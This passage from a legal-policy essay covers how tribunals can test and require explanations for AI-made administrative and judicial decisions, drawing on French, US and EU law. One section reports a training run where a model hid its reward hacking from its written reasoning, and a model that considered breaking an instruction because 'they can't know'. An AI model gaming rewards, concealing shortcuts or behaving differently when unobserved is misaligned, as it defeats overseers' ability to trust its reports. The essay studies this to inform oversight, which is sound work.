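Models do not always decide so early. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports how well probes predicted whether a model would act or abstain, on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, the probes scored 0.64 to 0.68, about the same as a prediction from the text alone. At the end they scored 0.976. The decision seems to have formed late in that model, so the reasoning could have contributed to it.

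Where the probe is placed affects what its result means. *Why2Speak* warns that after the model has written its explanation, its internal numbers may contain a copy of that explanation. A vendor could probe the model at that point, find a match with the stated reasons and advertise it as proof of faithfulness, although the probe may only have detected the copy.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether readings of a model's internals help predict what the model will do, which is closer to what a tribunal needs. They first collected thousands of odd behaviours and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 runs, but in one of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading labels in the code. They then gave an AI predictor a transcript of one of these behaviours and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change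 the behaviour.

Some predictors could also use one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words or labelled features. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models or any of the three families of predictor. The tools often picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The researchers excluded methods that alter internal activity because these come close to running the experiment itself.

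For now, editing the file is a better test than reading the model's internal activity, which an authority that rents a commercial model usually cannot access. A complete investigation by Karvonen and colleagues, with five to fifteen edits, cost only about one or two dollars.

### When faithful reasons are not legal reasons

An accurate account of why a system reached a decision may be useless as a legal justification. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a program to predict from case documents whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. They used two methods to identify the text fragments that led to each prediction.

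The researchers tested the fragments by running the program on them alone, and then on the document without them. If the fragments matter, the prediction should hold in the first test and weaken in the second. The better method scored 0.61 and 0.78 on these two tests, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random fragments.

A legal expert who saw only the fragments from ten cases was much less impressed. The fragments neither supported a violation nor were enough to establish one in seven of the ten cases for the better method and nine for the other. Many were just a few words, such as "stated that, based", or parts of dates. Another expert, who picked out passages by hand, chose whole paragraphs that told a coherent story.

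The experiment can't show whether the program relied on scraps of text or the methods described it badly. It was also small, and it tested LEGAL-BERT, an older and much simpler model that classifies texts and does not write reasons. But it shows that a good faithfulness score does not guarantee a good legal reason, so a tribunal has to check for both. If a system did refuse a claim because of part of a date, faithful reasons would at least give the claimant a strong ground of appeal.

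Namazov and colleagues also tried replacing the expert with three language models. The best score for agreement with the expert was 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Because the test used only 30 sets of fragments, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.71. An authority should not yet rely on such models to decide whether its system's grounds are legally relevant.

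### Fixing the findings before the result

A better procedure might prevent some rationalizations. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied language models that grade document summaries; they did not study courts or legal decisions. The models compared two summaries, one by a language model and one by an older kind of program. The researchers kept the texts the same but hid the source labels, showed them correctly, swapped them or replaced them with a meaningless badge. False and meaningless labels substantially affected both the grades and the explanations.

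In the procedure that worked best, the model first wrote notes on each criterion, citing passages from the source. The software then locked the notes, and the model had to base its scores on them alone. This made the grades and explanations much less sensitive to the labels.

An AI adjudicator could work in a similar way. One run would write findings on each disputed issue with page references, and a separate run would decide the case from the locked findings alone. If the findings omit the claimant's nationality, it cannot affect the second run. But it can still affect the first, which might describe the same hospital certificate as "detailed" for one claimant and "brief" for another, so the authority would still have to run the swap test on the whole procedure. Nobody has shown that the benefit carries over from grading summaries to deciding cases.

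### What a tribunal could reasonably require as proof

Wang proposes a standard for researchers who use language models to explain human decisions, and much of it suits a tribunal too. A researcher must state what the explanation is about, show that a mere rationalizer could not have passed the same test, and claim no more than the evidence covers.

A tribunal should therefore first ask the authority for a claim precise enough to test, such as "Nationality does not change the result of housing benefit claims in the version we used in March", rather than "Our system is explainable". The authority should support the claim with swap tests on that version, and report the number of pairs, the differences in each direction and the differences between identical runs. If there were no differences, the tribunal can divide three by the number of pairs to estimate an upper limit on the remaining risk,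 then decide whether that risk is acceptable. For rulings on someone's liberty, home or main income, 400 pairs are too few.

General tests do not settle an individual case, so the authority should also rerun the disputed file. Thirty runs per version, the number that Karvonen and colleagues used, are enough to reveal a large effect. For the late unemployment claim, the results might look like this:

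| Version of the file | Refusals in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| As filed, on day 34 | 28 |
| Filed on day 29 | 0 |
| Filed on day 34, with a postcode across the river | 5 |

The second row shows that the stated ground was genuine, because the system accepted the claim every time it was submitted on time. The third row shows that the postcode also mattered, so the refusal letter was unfaithful even though the ground it gave contributed to the refusal. An authority that tested only the stated ground would have missed the postcode's effect.

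Wang's point about rationalizers suggests a further check. The authority gives a second model the file and the decision, and asks it to write reasons. An independent tester then uses each set of reasons to predict how the original system will decide altered versions of the file. If the second model's reasons predict those decisions as well as the system's own reasons do, the test provides no evidence that the system's own reasons are more closely connected to its decision.

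Written reasoning can still be useful evidence, but mainly against the authority. If the reasoning relies on the claimant's nationality, the tribunal has good reason to suspect that nationality affected the decision. The tribunal learns little if the reasoning does not mention nationality, or if the system answers no when the authority asks it whether nationality played a part.

When a claimant names a specific feature and gives some reason to suspect it influenced the decision, the authority should have to run the test. The claimant usually can't, and a few dozen runs cost the authority little money. Requiring the authority to prove that nothing unstated had any influence would be unreasonable, because the list of possible features is endless.

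An authority can carry out this test only if it can still run the system that made the decision. Providers replace their models often, and a test of the new version is weak evidence of how the old one reached a ruling. The authority should therefore keep the instructions, the settings and any documents the system retrieved, and it should require the provider by contract to keep the model available until the time for appeals has passed. If the authority can't rerun the decision, the tribunal could reasonably treat the stated reasons as unproven and have a person decide the case again from the file.

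## Deciding how much of the deliberation to disclose

To rerun an AI system's decision, a tribunal needs the instructions, settings and documents that went into it. When people make the decision, the law keeps the equivalent material secret. A losing party cannot find out what three judges said to each other before they agreed, or ask one of them what decided the case. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but lawyers developed them for human decision-makers, and they only partly apply to machines.

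### Why human deliberation is secret

French judges swear an oath to keep their deliberations secret. A French judgment names the judges on the panel but doesn't record how each voted, and judges may not publish dissents. Lawyers usually defend the rule on four grounds. Judges speak more candidly in private, for instance when they try out an argument they may later drop. They are more independent if a minister or a violent defendant can't learn who voted for what. A ruling has more authority if it comes from the court as a whole. It is also easier to treat as final if nobody can reopen it by showing that one judge had doubts.

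US judges publish dissents, but outsiders cannot question them about how they reached a decision. The Supreme Court gave officials the same protection in the *Morgan* cases, four rulings between 1936 and 1941 about the maximum fees that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1936 the Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the Secretary had to consider the evidence and arguments personally, though subordinates could sift them first. The agents later questioned the Secretary, Henry Wallace, in court about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In 1941 the Court said he should never have been questioned in this way, because nobody may question a judge like that. The rule has an exception for strong evidence of bad faith.

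An official must consider the case, but the losing party usually can't ask whether the official did. This makes it hard to challenge an official who signs ninety AI recommendations in a morning. A log of which documents the official opened, and for how long, would provide some evidence. Because it records conduct rather than thoughts, a court could arguably read it without questioning the official.

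### Whether the four grounds hold for a machine

The need for candour is the weakest reason for keeping an AI system's deliberation secret, because a language model has no career to protect or colleagues to embarrass. But when a judge types "could I disbelieve this witness?" into a drafting tool, the prompt is part of the judge's own deliberation and deserves the same protection as a remark to a colleague.

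The authority that runs the system may also fear disclosure and switch off its logs to avoid it. The *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) of the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French statutes against the constitution, recalls a 2017 ruling that addressed a similar risk with ministers' archives. The ruling let ministers control early access to their papers, partly because this encouraged them to preserve the papers and hand them over. Software logs are much easier to regulate than a minister's private notes, though, so a legal duty to keep them is a better answer than secrecy.

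Secret deliberation protects judges' independence by shielding them from outside pressure, but with an AI system it would hide that pressure. Although nobody can threaten a model, a ministry can add a line to its instructions telling it to doubt hospital certificates, which may change every ruling from the next morning on.

A court's collective authority depends on it speaking with one voice. An AI system can also have something like a split vote. In the hypothetical rerun of the late unemployment claim, it refused the claim in 28 of 30 runs. Publishing that figure would hardly damage the ruling, but a split of 16 to 14 would rightly damage it badly, because the applicant would have lost almost by chance.

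Of the reasons for keeping deliberations secret, finality applies best to AI systems. An authority can rerun a stored system years later, when a human judge would have forgotten the case, so losing applicants may be tempted to keep requesting reruns. If the system accepts a claim in 2 runs out of 30 on average, an applicant who can demand 30 more runs has about an 87% chance of getting at least one acceptance (1 − (28/30)^30). A tribunal should therefore fix the number of runs in advance, compare rates rather than single results, and allow the test only within the time limit for an appeal.

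### Algorithms that an authority cannot explain

The Conseil constitutionnel has ruled twice on how much an authority must disclose about an algorithm. Decision 2018-765 DC concerned a data protection law that let authorities make individual decisions solely by algorithm. The law's opponents argued that officials would stop judging individual situations. They added that if an algorithm could revise its own rules, the authority would not know which rules had produced its decision.

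The Conseil constitutionnel (2018) upheld the law because it came with three conditions:

- The decision must say that an algorithm produced it, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main features on request.
- The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which may not then rely solely on the algorithm.
- The algorithm must not process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health.

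The Conseil concluded from the first condition that an authority may not use an algorithm as the sole basis for a decision if disclosing how the algorithm works would reveal certain protected secrets.

The authority must also control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, intelligibly and in detail, how it handled their case. The Conseil held that this rules out algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's control and approval.

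An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, proposed the wording about a detailed explanation. Its stated aim was to stop authorities from making automated decisions with algorithms they cannot explain, and it gave deep learning, the technique behind language models, as an example. The Conseil's ban is narrower and, like the EU ruling on airline screening, does not cover a model that stays fixed after release. But an authority using such a model could still fail the duty to explain. It can describe the instructions it gave the model, but only testing can show what the model did with one applicant's file, and only in part.

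In any case, the third condition would bar a French authority from leaving the decision on the late unemployment claim to an algorithm alone, because the file contains proof of a hospital stay, which is health data.

### Admission panels and their criteria

Decision 2020-834 QPC concerned Parcoursup, the online platform through which French students apply to university. Its predecessor allocated places on non-selective courses automatically, by school district, order of preference and family situation, and drew lots between tied applicants. Applicants who complained received a standard reply that did not explain the algorithm. Under Parcoursup, the ranking went back to a panel at each university, which may use its own algorithm to help.

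The national platform's source code is public, but the statute let universities withhold their local algorithms to protect the secrecy of the panels' deliberations. The student union UNEF challenged this. AFP (2020) reported an argument that publishing the local algorithms would show whether panels held other things against applicants, such as having repeated a school year.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020) accepted that secrecy protects the independence of admissions panels and the authority of their decisions. Parliament had regarded the choice of detailed criteria as inseparable from the assessment of each application, so disclosing the criteria would reveal part of the deliberation. But the Conseil thought it disproportionate to keep the criteria from the public after the admission round ended.

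| When | Who | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before the applications | Applicants, and others on request | The skills expected and the general criteria |
| After a refusal | The applicant, on request | The detailed criteria, their weights and the academic reasons for the refusal |
| After the admission round | The public | The criteria used and how far algorithms helped to apply them |

Both sides welcomed the result. UNEF's *Parcoursup* (2020) announced the end of opacity, while the Conférence des présidents d'université's *La décision du Conseil constitutionnel stabilise juridiquement Parcoursup* (2020) stressed that the Conseil had upheld the secrecy of deliberations. The university presidents were closer to the text of the decision. UNEF wrote that universities would have to publish their algorithms, but the decision requires them to disclose only their criteria and how far they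 used algorithms. Settling the question about repeated years would still take a swap test, because a panel that penalised them could leave that off its list of criteria.

Together, the two decisions give authorities an incentive to have a person sign off on an algorithm's output, because that is enough to keep the algorithm secret. The Conseil's commentary distinguishes the two on the ground that Parcoursup decisions are not fully automated, which is sensible if the panels really deliberate. But a panel that approves a computer's ranking in ten minutes gets the same secrecy as one that argues for two days, while a system that decides alone gets none. The law should give this protection only to authorities that can show people deliberated.

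France's general rules are better in this respect. According to a report from Vie publique, the transparency duties introduced in 2016 apply whenever an algorithm makes or helps make an individual administrative decision. However, another amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed that a missing notice should void a decision only if an algorithm alone had made it. Under that rule, too, an authority could protect its decisions by having a nominal human reviewer.

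### What an authority could publish

An authority that wants to disclose more than its reasons has four main options. The table applies them to the late unemployment claim.

| Material | What it could reveal | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI use | That a system drafted the refusal | It does not help the applicant test the grounds |
| Prompts and model version | That the official asked for a refusal before asking for reasons | Prompts may contain a judge's private thoughts |
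| Written reasoning | That the model discussed the postcode | Readers may take silence about the postcode as proof that it did not matter |
| Full logs | Retrieved documents, earlier drafts, edits and the time spent on review | They contain other people's data and perhaps a vendor's trade secrets |

A notice that AI was used takes little effort and should be routine, but it achieves little alone. The Canadian letter that refused Kémy Adé residence included one but still described someone else's job. The EU's AI Act requires a notice on some AI-generated texts that inform the public, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A judge who signs an AI-generated draft will usually fall within this exception.

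Prompts are probably the most underrated item to disclose. If the log contains "dismiss the claim and write reasons", anyone can see that the opinion is a rationalization. The standing instructions an authority uses in every case are more like internal rules, and applicants should be able to read them. Some applicants will tailor their claims to the instructions, but people already do that with published guidance.

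A model's written reasoning can reveal more than its ruling does, as Young's experiment with planted hints showed. Some providers choose for commercial reasons to show summaries instead of the full reasoning. OpenAI has itself released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard, that label content under a written policy and supply their full reasoning. An authority could require the same access when it buys a drafting tool.

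### Hendrickx's proposal

The legal scholar Victoria Hendrickx has set out a much fuller duty for judges who use AI. They would give "pragmatic" reasons, which explain how they used the system, and technical reasons, which explain how it works. She does not ask them to reveal their true motives.

The pragmatic reasons would cover the model version, its known faults, and at what stage and why the judge used it. The judge would also say how the output affected the ruling, whether it changed the judge's initial view, and how the judge checked the output. If the system generated text, the judge would mark the passages that rely on it and disclose the prompts. The technical reasons would always include general information about the system, such as its design, training data and measured performance. Where necessary, they would also explain why the system produced a particular output in the case.

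Hendrickx lists so many drawbacks that she ends without firmly endorsing the idea:

- Few judges could explain how a complex model works, even after training.
- Current technical methods give approximations that may be inconsistent or wrong.
- Long technical passages can bury the reasons that matter to the parties.
- Explanations may not stop people from relying too heavily on AI. In one study, participants trusted an AI summary rather than work through the explanation.
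- Judges would have to answer for products that private companies designed.
- Losing parties would have more to appeal about, and judges would lose much of the time that AI had saved them.
- A duty to document every step could leave judges less room to develop the law.

Most of these objections are much stronger against technical reasons than against pragmatic ones. A court can publish one technical description of each system, written by people who understand it, and judges can cite the version they used. Software can record most of the pragmatic details automatically, including the prompts and the passages the judge kept.

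Asking judges about their initial view is of little use unless they wrote it down before seeing the draft, because people are bad at reporting what changed their minds. Hendrickx also mentions reviewability, an alternative that involves keeping thorough records of the whole process instead of explaining the model. A record that lets someone rerun the file is more useful to an applicant who suspects that a postcode affected the decision than a page about the model's training data.

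### A voluntary disclosure and an immune judge

In 2025 Christopher McNall, a judge in the UK's First-tier Tribunal, disclosed in a tax ruling that he had used AI. The ruling, *VP Evans v HMRC*, dealt with a procedural dispute about the disclosure of documents. McNall had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the papers and had checked the summaries, but had not used it for legal research. He explained that the matter was suitable for AI use because he was deciding it on written submissions and did not have to assess anyone's honesty. He also said that the decision was his own.

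British guidance did not oblige him to say any of this. His few paragraphs cover a good part of Hendrickx's pragmatic list, including the tool used, the stage at which it was used and the check on its output, which suggests that this half of the proposal is workable. But when disclosure is voluntary, judges have a reason to say nothing, because disclosing AI use invites questions that they can usually avoid by staying silent.

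Suing a judge is unlikely to reveal how the judge reached a ruling, at least in the United States. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant sued a Nevada state judge for allegedly relying wholly on AI to issue a ruling. The litigant argued that judicial immunity did not apply because a ruling without human thought was not a "judicial act". According to *Reason*, federal judge Gloria Navarro rejected this argument and dismissed the case in August 2026. Immunity depends on the kind of act the judge performed, and issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function however the judge arrives at it.

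Navarro therefore never had to find out whether the allegation was true. The litigant can still raise the objection on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings, but an appeal court would have little evidence to assess if the state judge had kept no record and no rule required one.

### When training rewards good-looking reasoning

Machine learning researchers have a serious objection to publishing a model's written reasoning. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, training may remove signs of bad behaviour from the text without stopping the behaviour.

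Google did this by accident in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, as *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes. Taking shortcuts, which developers call reward hacking, means earning a high score without doing the task properly. The figures also appear in a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

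| Measure | Change during the training run |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% of all shortcuts |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. This was one small run that did not involve legal decisions or any model that Google released. Even at the end, the model mentioned most of the shortcuts in its reasoning.

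Models can also take account of being observed. OpenAI has published written reasoning in which a model that had been instructed not to use code considered using it anyway. The model wrote "they can't know?", then noted that people could inspect the conversation and decided to comply. The old argument about candour therefore partly applies to models. They have no careers to protect, but training can make their reasoning less frank when somebody grades that reasoning.

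The danger comes from how developers and authorities respond to publication, since publishing the reasoning does not itself change a model's weights. A provider might train its model to avoid the kinds of passages that drew complaints. An authority might choose between two tools by reading their published reasoning. If postcodes affect both tools' outputs but only one tool's reasoning mentions them, the authority will probably buy the tool that leaves them out.

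### Publication or access for auditors

Showing the reasoning only to independent auditors reduces this pressure, provided the provider never uses their findings to grade the reasoning. If an auditor reports that the reasoning mentioned a postcode, the provider should have to show with new swap tests that the postcode no longer changes results, and it should not be enough that the reasoning no longer mentions it. Auditors can also read full logs without exposing a claimant's medical history or a judge's unfinished thoughts to the public.

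But an auditor who samples a few hundred files will probably never open the one that matters to a particular tenant. Auditors may also depend on the authority for their fees or next contract. And if a court decided an appeal on material the tenant could not see, that would raise a separate fairness problem.

Who gets access should depend on the material. An authority should publish a notice, the model version and the model's standing instructions with every ruling. None of these requires a model to produce text that someone might grade. Parties who appeal should get the written reasoning and the prompts in their own case, except for prompts in which a judge was thinking aloud. This would still put some pressure on the reasoning, but far less than making every text public. A party who is about to lose a home also has a better claim to that text than a researcher or a journalist. Full logs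 should go to the auditor and, where a dispute requires it, to the reviewing court.

Contracts should forbid the provider from training its models on how their written reasoning looks to any of these readers. The auditor should test compliance by planting hints in sample files and tracking how often the reasoning mentions them. If the reasoning mentions the hints less often after an update, but the hints still change as many results, the reasoning has become less informative, even if it reads better.

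## Answering a person who asks how an automated decision was made

In the EU, data protection law lets people who have been refused by a computer write to the organisation responsible and ask why, without appealing first. This right covers private companies as well as public bodies, and it exists alongside the general EU duty to state reasons.

### The request

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, the *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In a benefit case, this is normally the authority, even if it rents the software. Article 15 lets people ask a controller for a copy of their data, and the controller normally has a month to reply. For certain automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) also requires the controller to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the expected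 consequences for the person.

Article 22 covers those decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a *solely automated decision*, one made without meaningful human involvement, if the decision has legal effects or affects them similarly seriously. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The limits are tighter for sensitive data. The late unemployment claim includes proof of a hospital stay, so software alone could decide it only with the applicant's explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest.

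Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of an automated decision about them. Only recital 71, in the preamble, mentions one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that no such right existed, because recitals are not binding and Article 22 leaves explanation out of its list of safeguards. They thought Article 15 promised only a general description of the system, partly because the GDPR uses the same words for what controllers must tell people before any decision is made. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé replied the same year that the articles should be read together, and that the information must be clear enough for people to use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision.

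On the first reading, a benefits office could answer that its software considers filing dates and excuses. On the second, it would have to explain why this applicant's hospital stay did not excuse filing four days late.

### When a score counts as the decision

People need to know who made a decision before they can ask for an explanation. For example, a bank refused a loan to OQ, a customer in Germany, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score, an estimate of how likely OQ was to repay. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that OQ asked SCHUFA for information about the logic involved and for the erasure of data. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

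A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that refusing credit is the kind of decision Article 22 covers, or that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the CJEU held that a score is a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person.

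The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then owe no explanation, and the bank generally could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

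The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that before OQ could win, the German court still had to decide whether the score had determined the refusal and whether an exception allowed the practice.

*SCHUFA* concerned a contract and two separate organisations, but its reasoning would also apply to a central agency that scores benefit claims for local offices. It applies less clearly where one authority runs the system and its own official signs the result. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities help in that case, because under them human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision.

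The Court did not define what counts as "strongly". An office is probably making solely automated decisions if it overturns one recommendation in 200, but probably not if it overturns 60. Applicants seldom know this rate, and Article 15 does not clearly require the office to disclose it.

### A refused phone contract

The CJEU largely settled the dispute about explaining automated decisions in a case from Austria. A phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency claimed a trade secret and lost in court in 2019.

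By then the agency had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her actually indicated very good credit. The agency lost but gave her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked the CJEU what information the agency had to give her.

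In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The main argument resembles Malgieri and Comandé's, since people cannot effectively contest a decision whose reasons they do not understand. The explanation has to meet several requirements:

- It must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.
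- It must let the person understand which of their data the system used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the Court, adds "and how".
- It must be concise and in plain language. A complex formula does not meet this requirement, and neither does a detailed description of every step.
- The complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from explaining it.

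The Court also suggested explaining a score by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. It left the Vienna court to decide whether that would be enough in CK's case. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the right existed, had recommended such explanations in a later article with Chris Russell.

The words "actually applied" matter most for an AI adjudicator. The European duties to state reasons mostly concern what the text of a ruling contains, so a rationalization can satisfy them, but an explanation under Article 15 has to report what the system did. If a postcode influenced a solely automated refusal, a letter that mentioned only the late filing would not comply, even if its legal grounds were sound. The Court also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the score it had shown CK and the profile behind the refusal.

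It is harder for people to find out whether the explanation is true. An expert in Vienna had proposed giving CK the formula, her value for each factor, the ranges of data that earned the same value, and a list of scores the agency had calculated in the six months before and after hers. She could then have checked whether the stated method produced those scores. The CJEU did not adopt this proposal. It said people can use another part of Article 15 to check that their own data are correct. But that check does not show whether the agency described its method honestly.

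Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, doubts that controllers can accurately explain complex models, because the usual techniques only approximate how a model reached its result. Douglas would therefore allow fully automated decisions only with models simple enough to trace. The objection is strong against a paragraph that claims to describe a language model's reasoning, but much weaker against a statement about how changing the data would affect the result, because the authority can test that on the system itself. After rerunning the late unemployment claim, for example, the office could truthfully report how often the system refused each version of the file, though those figures would not rule out causes the office had not tested.

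### When the answer contains a trade secret

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in its field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights in a scoring system can easily qualify. As a rule, Austrian law denied people access to information when disclosing it would compromise such a secret.

The CJEU ruled out a blanket exception for trade secrets. A controller that believes an answer contains a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Sometimes the person will see only part of it, but the controller cannot use secrecy to refuse all information.

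A public body that rents a model therefore cannot refuse to explain a decision just because the vendor owns the method. Its contract should let it give the material to a regulator; otherwise it may be unable to fulfil its duty. The procedure also depends on the regulator having staff who can understand a model's documentation and, ideally, run the model. A judge who receives 300 pages of specifications in confidence is not much better able than CK was to understand how the decision was made.

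### Decisions that a person signs

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can cover a decision that an AI system recommended and an official really considered, which Article 22 does not. According to the text reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when a *deployer*, the organisation using an AI system, bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

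Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits and creditworthiness. Article 86 excludes the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of that list. Other EU or national laws can add exceptions, and the right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, therefore argues that Article 86 "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. This is true of solely automated decisions, but officials sign many benefit refusals, and for those Article 86 may be the only one of the two rights available.

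Article 86 may also deliver less, because an office could claim to have explained the system's role by writing that the system recommended refusal and the officer agreed. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, argues that the standard from *Dun & Bradstreet* should apply to Article 86 too. That reading is sensible because the explanation in both laws is meant to help people use their other rights. But the laws are worded differently, and BEUC itself wants official guidelines. It also wants deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request.

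Article 86 can apply to judges because Annex III includes systems meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, as well as similar systems for arbitration and other private dispute resolution. But whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, so a judge who consults a general chatbot, as the Dutch judge did about solar panels, may not be covered. Software for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, is not covered. A provider can also decide that its system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, although it must document that assessment. The GDPR offers litigants little more, since a judge normally takes the final decision and data protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity.

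### Dates and reforms

The right in Article 86 probably has no systems to apply to until 2 December 2027. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers that the article would apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the EU's "Digital Omnibus on AI", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force. It does not change Article 86, but it postpones the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk until 2 December 2027.

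Systems already in use on that date stay outside the Act until someone changes their design significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefits office that installs a tool in 2027 and makes no significant design changes might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 for about three years.

The GDPR rights apply now, and the law reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the AI Act does not affect them. But in November 2025 the European Commission separately proposed amending the GDPR. The proposal would turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also let controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. A controller might try to use that rule against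 an applicant who is preparing a lawsuit, so anyone relying on Article 15 should check the proposal's status.

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now generally permits solely automated decisions if the controller tells the people affected and lets them respond, contest the result and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. People still have a right to information about the logic of a decision, but British courts do not have to follow *Dun & Bradstreet*.

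### Three answers to one applicant

In a hypothetical case, a city lends tenants the deposit for a flat, and software alone decides who gets a loan. It requires 50 points. An applicant scores 46 and asks why. The city could send the formula:

> S = 30 + 1.5m + 10r − 6p + 4e = 46

It could send a summary:

> We considered several factors, including your employment and payment history, and gave each an appropriate weight. Your score was too low.

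Or it could send a fuller account:

> A computer program refused your application because you scored 46 points and needed 50. Everyone starts with 30. You got 12 for eight months in your job and 10 because the rent is below 40% of your income. You lost 6 for one missed payment. You did not get the 4 points given to people who live east of the river. Any one of these changes would have been enough: no missed payment (52 points), eleven months in your job (50.5) or an address east of the river (50).

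The table compares the three answers with what *Dun & Bradstreet* requires. The last test is one that the Court only suggested.

| Test | Formula | Summary | Fuller account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data did the system use? | Unexplained letters | Two of the four facts | All four |
| How did it use them? | Clear only to someone who can decode the letters | Not stated | Points for each fact |
| Is it concise and plain? | Concise but not plain | Yes | Yes |
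| What would have changed the result? | The reader must calculate it | Not stated | Three changes |
| **Result** | **Fails** | **Fails** | **Passes, if it is true** |

The summary is the easiest to read but the least useful, and it resembles what Dun & Bradstreet told CK. The formula includes the address, as the letter *e*, so a lawyer with the key would learn more from it than from the summary. The Court held only that a formula is not enough by itself, so the city could attach the formula to the fuller account for anyone who wants to check the calculation.

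A fuller explanation lets the applicant object that the missed payment was the bank's mistake, or that the city should not award points for living east of the river. The second objection may be stronger, even though moving for four points would be unreasonable. An explanation should therefore include facts the applicant cannot reasonably change.

### Whether acting on the explanation would help

An accurate explanation can still give bad advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) starts with the example of a family who apply for US public housing and are ineligible for two separate reasons: their assets are above the limit, and they own a suitable home. A language model correctly explains that their assets are too high. If the family reduce their assets and reapply, the authority will refuse them again because of the home.

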